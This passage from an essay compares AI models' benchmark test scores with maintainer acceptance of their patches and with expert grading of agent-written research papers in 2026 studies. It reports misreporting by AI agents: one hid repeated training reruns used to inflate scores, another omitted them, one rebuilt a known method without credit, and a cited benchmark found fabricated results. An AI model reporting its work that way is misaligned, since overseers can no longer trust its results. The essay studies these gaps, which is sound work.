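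The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, except that a patch didn't need to include its own tests, which made it a little easier for the models' patches to pass. The main analysis counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

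The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The gaps that METR published imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
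| Before the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After the adjustment | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The maintainers would have merged about two in five of the models' patches that passed the tests, compared with about two in three of the human-written ones.

Dividing by 0.68 is a simple version of the correction for verifier errors, with the maintainers as the verifier. It assumes that they reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they accepted one in ten of the bad patches that passed the tests, the adjusted average would be about 30% instead of 34%. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted average between 28% and 42%, still well below the 58% that the tests gave.

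METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good enough if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious because the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Style judgments are partly a matter of taste, but a patch that leaves the bug in place is wrong, and some of those patches had passed the tests.

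The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. This raised the test score but hardly changed the acceptance rate, because maintainers still reject patches that have only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code, an improvement that shows up only in the acceptance rate because the tests can't detect clumsy code.

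Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error of that difference is 5.5 points, so it is not significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The data cover five models and three projects, which are too few to establish a trend, and in scikit-learn the gap seemed to be narrowing.

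METR also estimated time horizons under both standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. If horizons double every four months, a sixfold difference corresponds to a delay of ten or eleven months. These estimates are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

### What METR does and doesn't claim

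METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise its patch after review, which human developers usually get. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might do better.

The review wasn't fully realistic either. The maintainers worked on old versions of their projects without the automated checks they would normally run. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse by comparison.

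A smaller METR study from 2025 had already suggested that passing tests overstates how usable a patch is. METR's own staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. They knew that a model had written it, and nobody measured how often they would have rejected human work. The tasks were also much larger, with human patches averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Because of these differences, the two results can't show whether the gap changed between 2025 and 2026.

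One reason METR asked was that another of its 2025 studies had found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown is a little less surprising if many of those solutions would have needed more work before merging.

### An apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit

In its main analysis, METR assumed that patches which fail the tests are bad. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited from the same benchmark, and the most common flaw was tests that reject correct patches.

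Most of the conflict comes from how each team chose its sample. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had struggled with, where unfair tests are concentrated. METR took its failing patches from a pilot and a later check, without selecting for tasks that models kept failing.

Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch deserved to pass. If a model wrote a bad patch for a task with an unfair test, OpenAI would count the task as flawed, but METR would record no error.

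METR's 3.7% is also very uncertain because it is based on one case in 27, and the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Even that rate would not remove the gap. About 42% of the models' attempts failed the tests, so if maintainers would have accepted 19% of those patches, the acceptance rate before adjustment would rise only from 23% to 31%. The tests in SWE-bench Verified can therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on many others.

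### Rediscovering a training method

Research is more open-ended than writing a patch for a specific request, because the agent must also decide what to try, when to give up on an idea and when the evidence is good enough. Two studies in 2026 gave agents whole research problems.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

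GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous count. It also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models reported inflated results after repeating nearly identical training runs, which can produce a higher score by chance. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. A program could calculate the final benchmark score in this test, but people still had to read the agents' records to find out whether the improvement was real and whether the idea was new.

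Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. The difficulty therefore lay in making the idea work as well as in coming up with it. But the test used a single paper, so it can't show how often this happens.

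### Graded by people who knew the answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

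Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions expected technical errors to stop the agents, but this didn't happen. The original researchers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

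However, the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the promising ideas too early and presented weak negative results as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might be useful as a training reward, but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. AI reviewers can also approve bad work. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), an earlier benchmark found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of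 its coding agents' tasks, and a paper can read well even if nobody ran the experiments it describes.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, to check whether their set-up had caused the earlier failures. Sol found a better dataset but had most of the same problems. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

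Sol honestly reported a negative result in this experiment, although the same model hid its reruns in Epoch's test. One possible reason is that Epoch's test gave it a number to raise. Two experiments with different instructions can't establish that, but it would fit what happens when models train against a flawed checker.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence is the two rejected papers and the rapid progress on tests that a program can score. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the shadow evaluations, so this isn't independent support. The paper discusses how their views might have influenced it.

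The rejected papers are good evidence of a gap between checked scores and performance on open-ended work in mid-2026. They can't show that the gap is growing, because that requires measurements of open-ended work from at least two different times. METR's maintainer study has such measurements, but the trend in them is weak.

Other evidence also shows more clearly that a gap exists than how it is changing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, time horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's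 internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This suggests that the gap is growing, but the comparison covers only a few months and depends on converting index scores into time horizons.

METR's November update added some open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

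Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

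These positions are closer than they sound, because a constant delay can look like a growing gap. Suppose scores on open-ended work follow exactly the same path as scores on checkable work, two years later:

| Year | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 44 points |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 44 points |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 19 points |

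The useful measurement is how long open-ended work takes to reach a level that checkable work reached earlier. Todd is right if that delay stays at about two years, and Kapoor and colleagues are right if it keeps getting longer. The size of the gap can mislead, because it triples by year 3, and someone who stopped measuring then might conclude that open-ended work was being left behind.

Measuring the delay would require grading several generations of models on the same kinds of open-ended task, to the same standard. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations regularly. This would help, but two papers at a time will give a very noisy trend. Each round also needs new unpublished questions, and their difficulty may vary. Running an older model on every new set would show how much of any change in results came from the questions.

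The answer matters most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts quick progress on verifiable goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but says this alone probably wouldn't lead to explosive progress. Todd replies that finding better learning algorithms is probably verifiable too. InnovationEval tested models on a version of this task and they had little success, but the test covered only models from 2026 and one target.

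### Ability, missing instructions or noisy reviewers?

Noise in human review explains part of the gap in METR's study. Without the human baseline, the gap would have looked like 35 points instead of 24. Noise can't easily explain the rest, because the same maintainers judged both groups of patches and accepted the human-written ones much more often.

The research studies have no such baseline. Conference reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But noise alone probably doesn't explain scores of 2 and 1 from confident experts, especially when AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults. Bias is harder to rule out, because the reviewers had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had six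 days. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same question and six days, then have experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

Missing instructions probably account for many of the rejected patches. A model that doesn't know a project's conventions may break them even if it could easily follow them if told about them. Missing instructions are less likely to explain the patches that didn't fix the bug, because the model had a description of the bug. METR's study doesn't show how many patches a round of feedback would have made acceptable, because no model received feedback.

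In the shadow evaluations, the agents got feedback and detailed instructions but used both poorly. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. This looks more like a lack of ability, at least for those models with that software. But agent software affects how well a model keeps track of instructions over several days, and trying one alternative with one other model doesn't rule out the software as a cause.

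Giving models the kind of review human developers get would better distinguish these explanations. Maintainers could comment on patches from models and from people, let both revise their patches, and have other maintainers judge the results without knowing which came from models. If the gap closed after one round of revision, the models had mostly lacked information about what the project wanted. If it remained after several, the models were probably unable to do the work to that standard.
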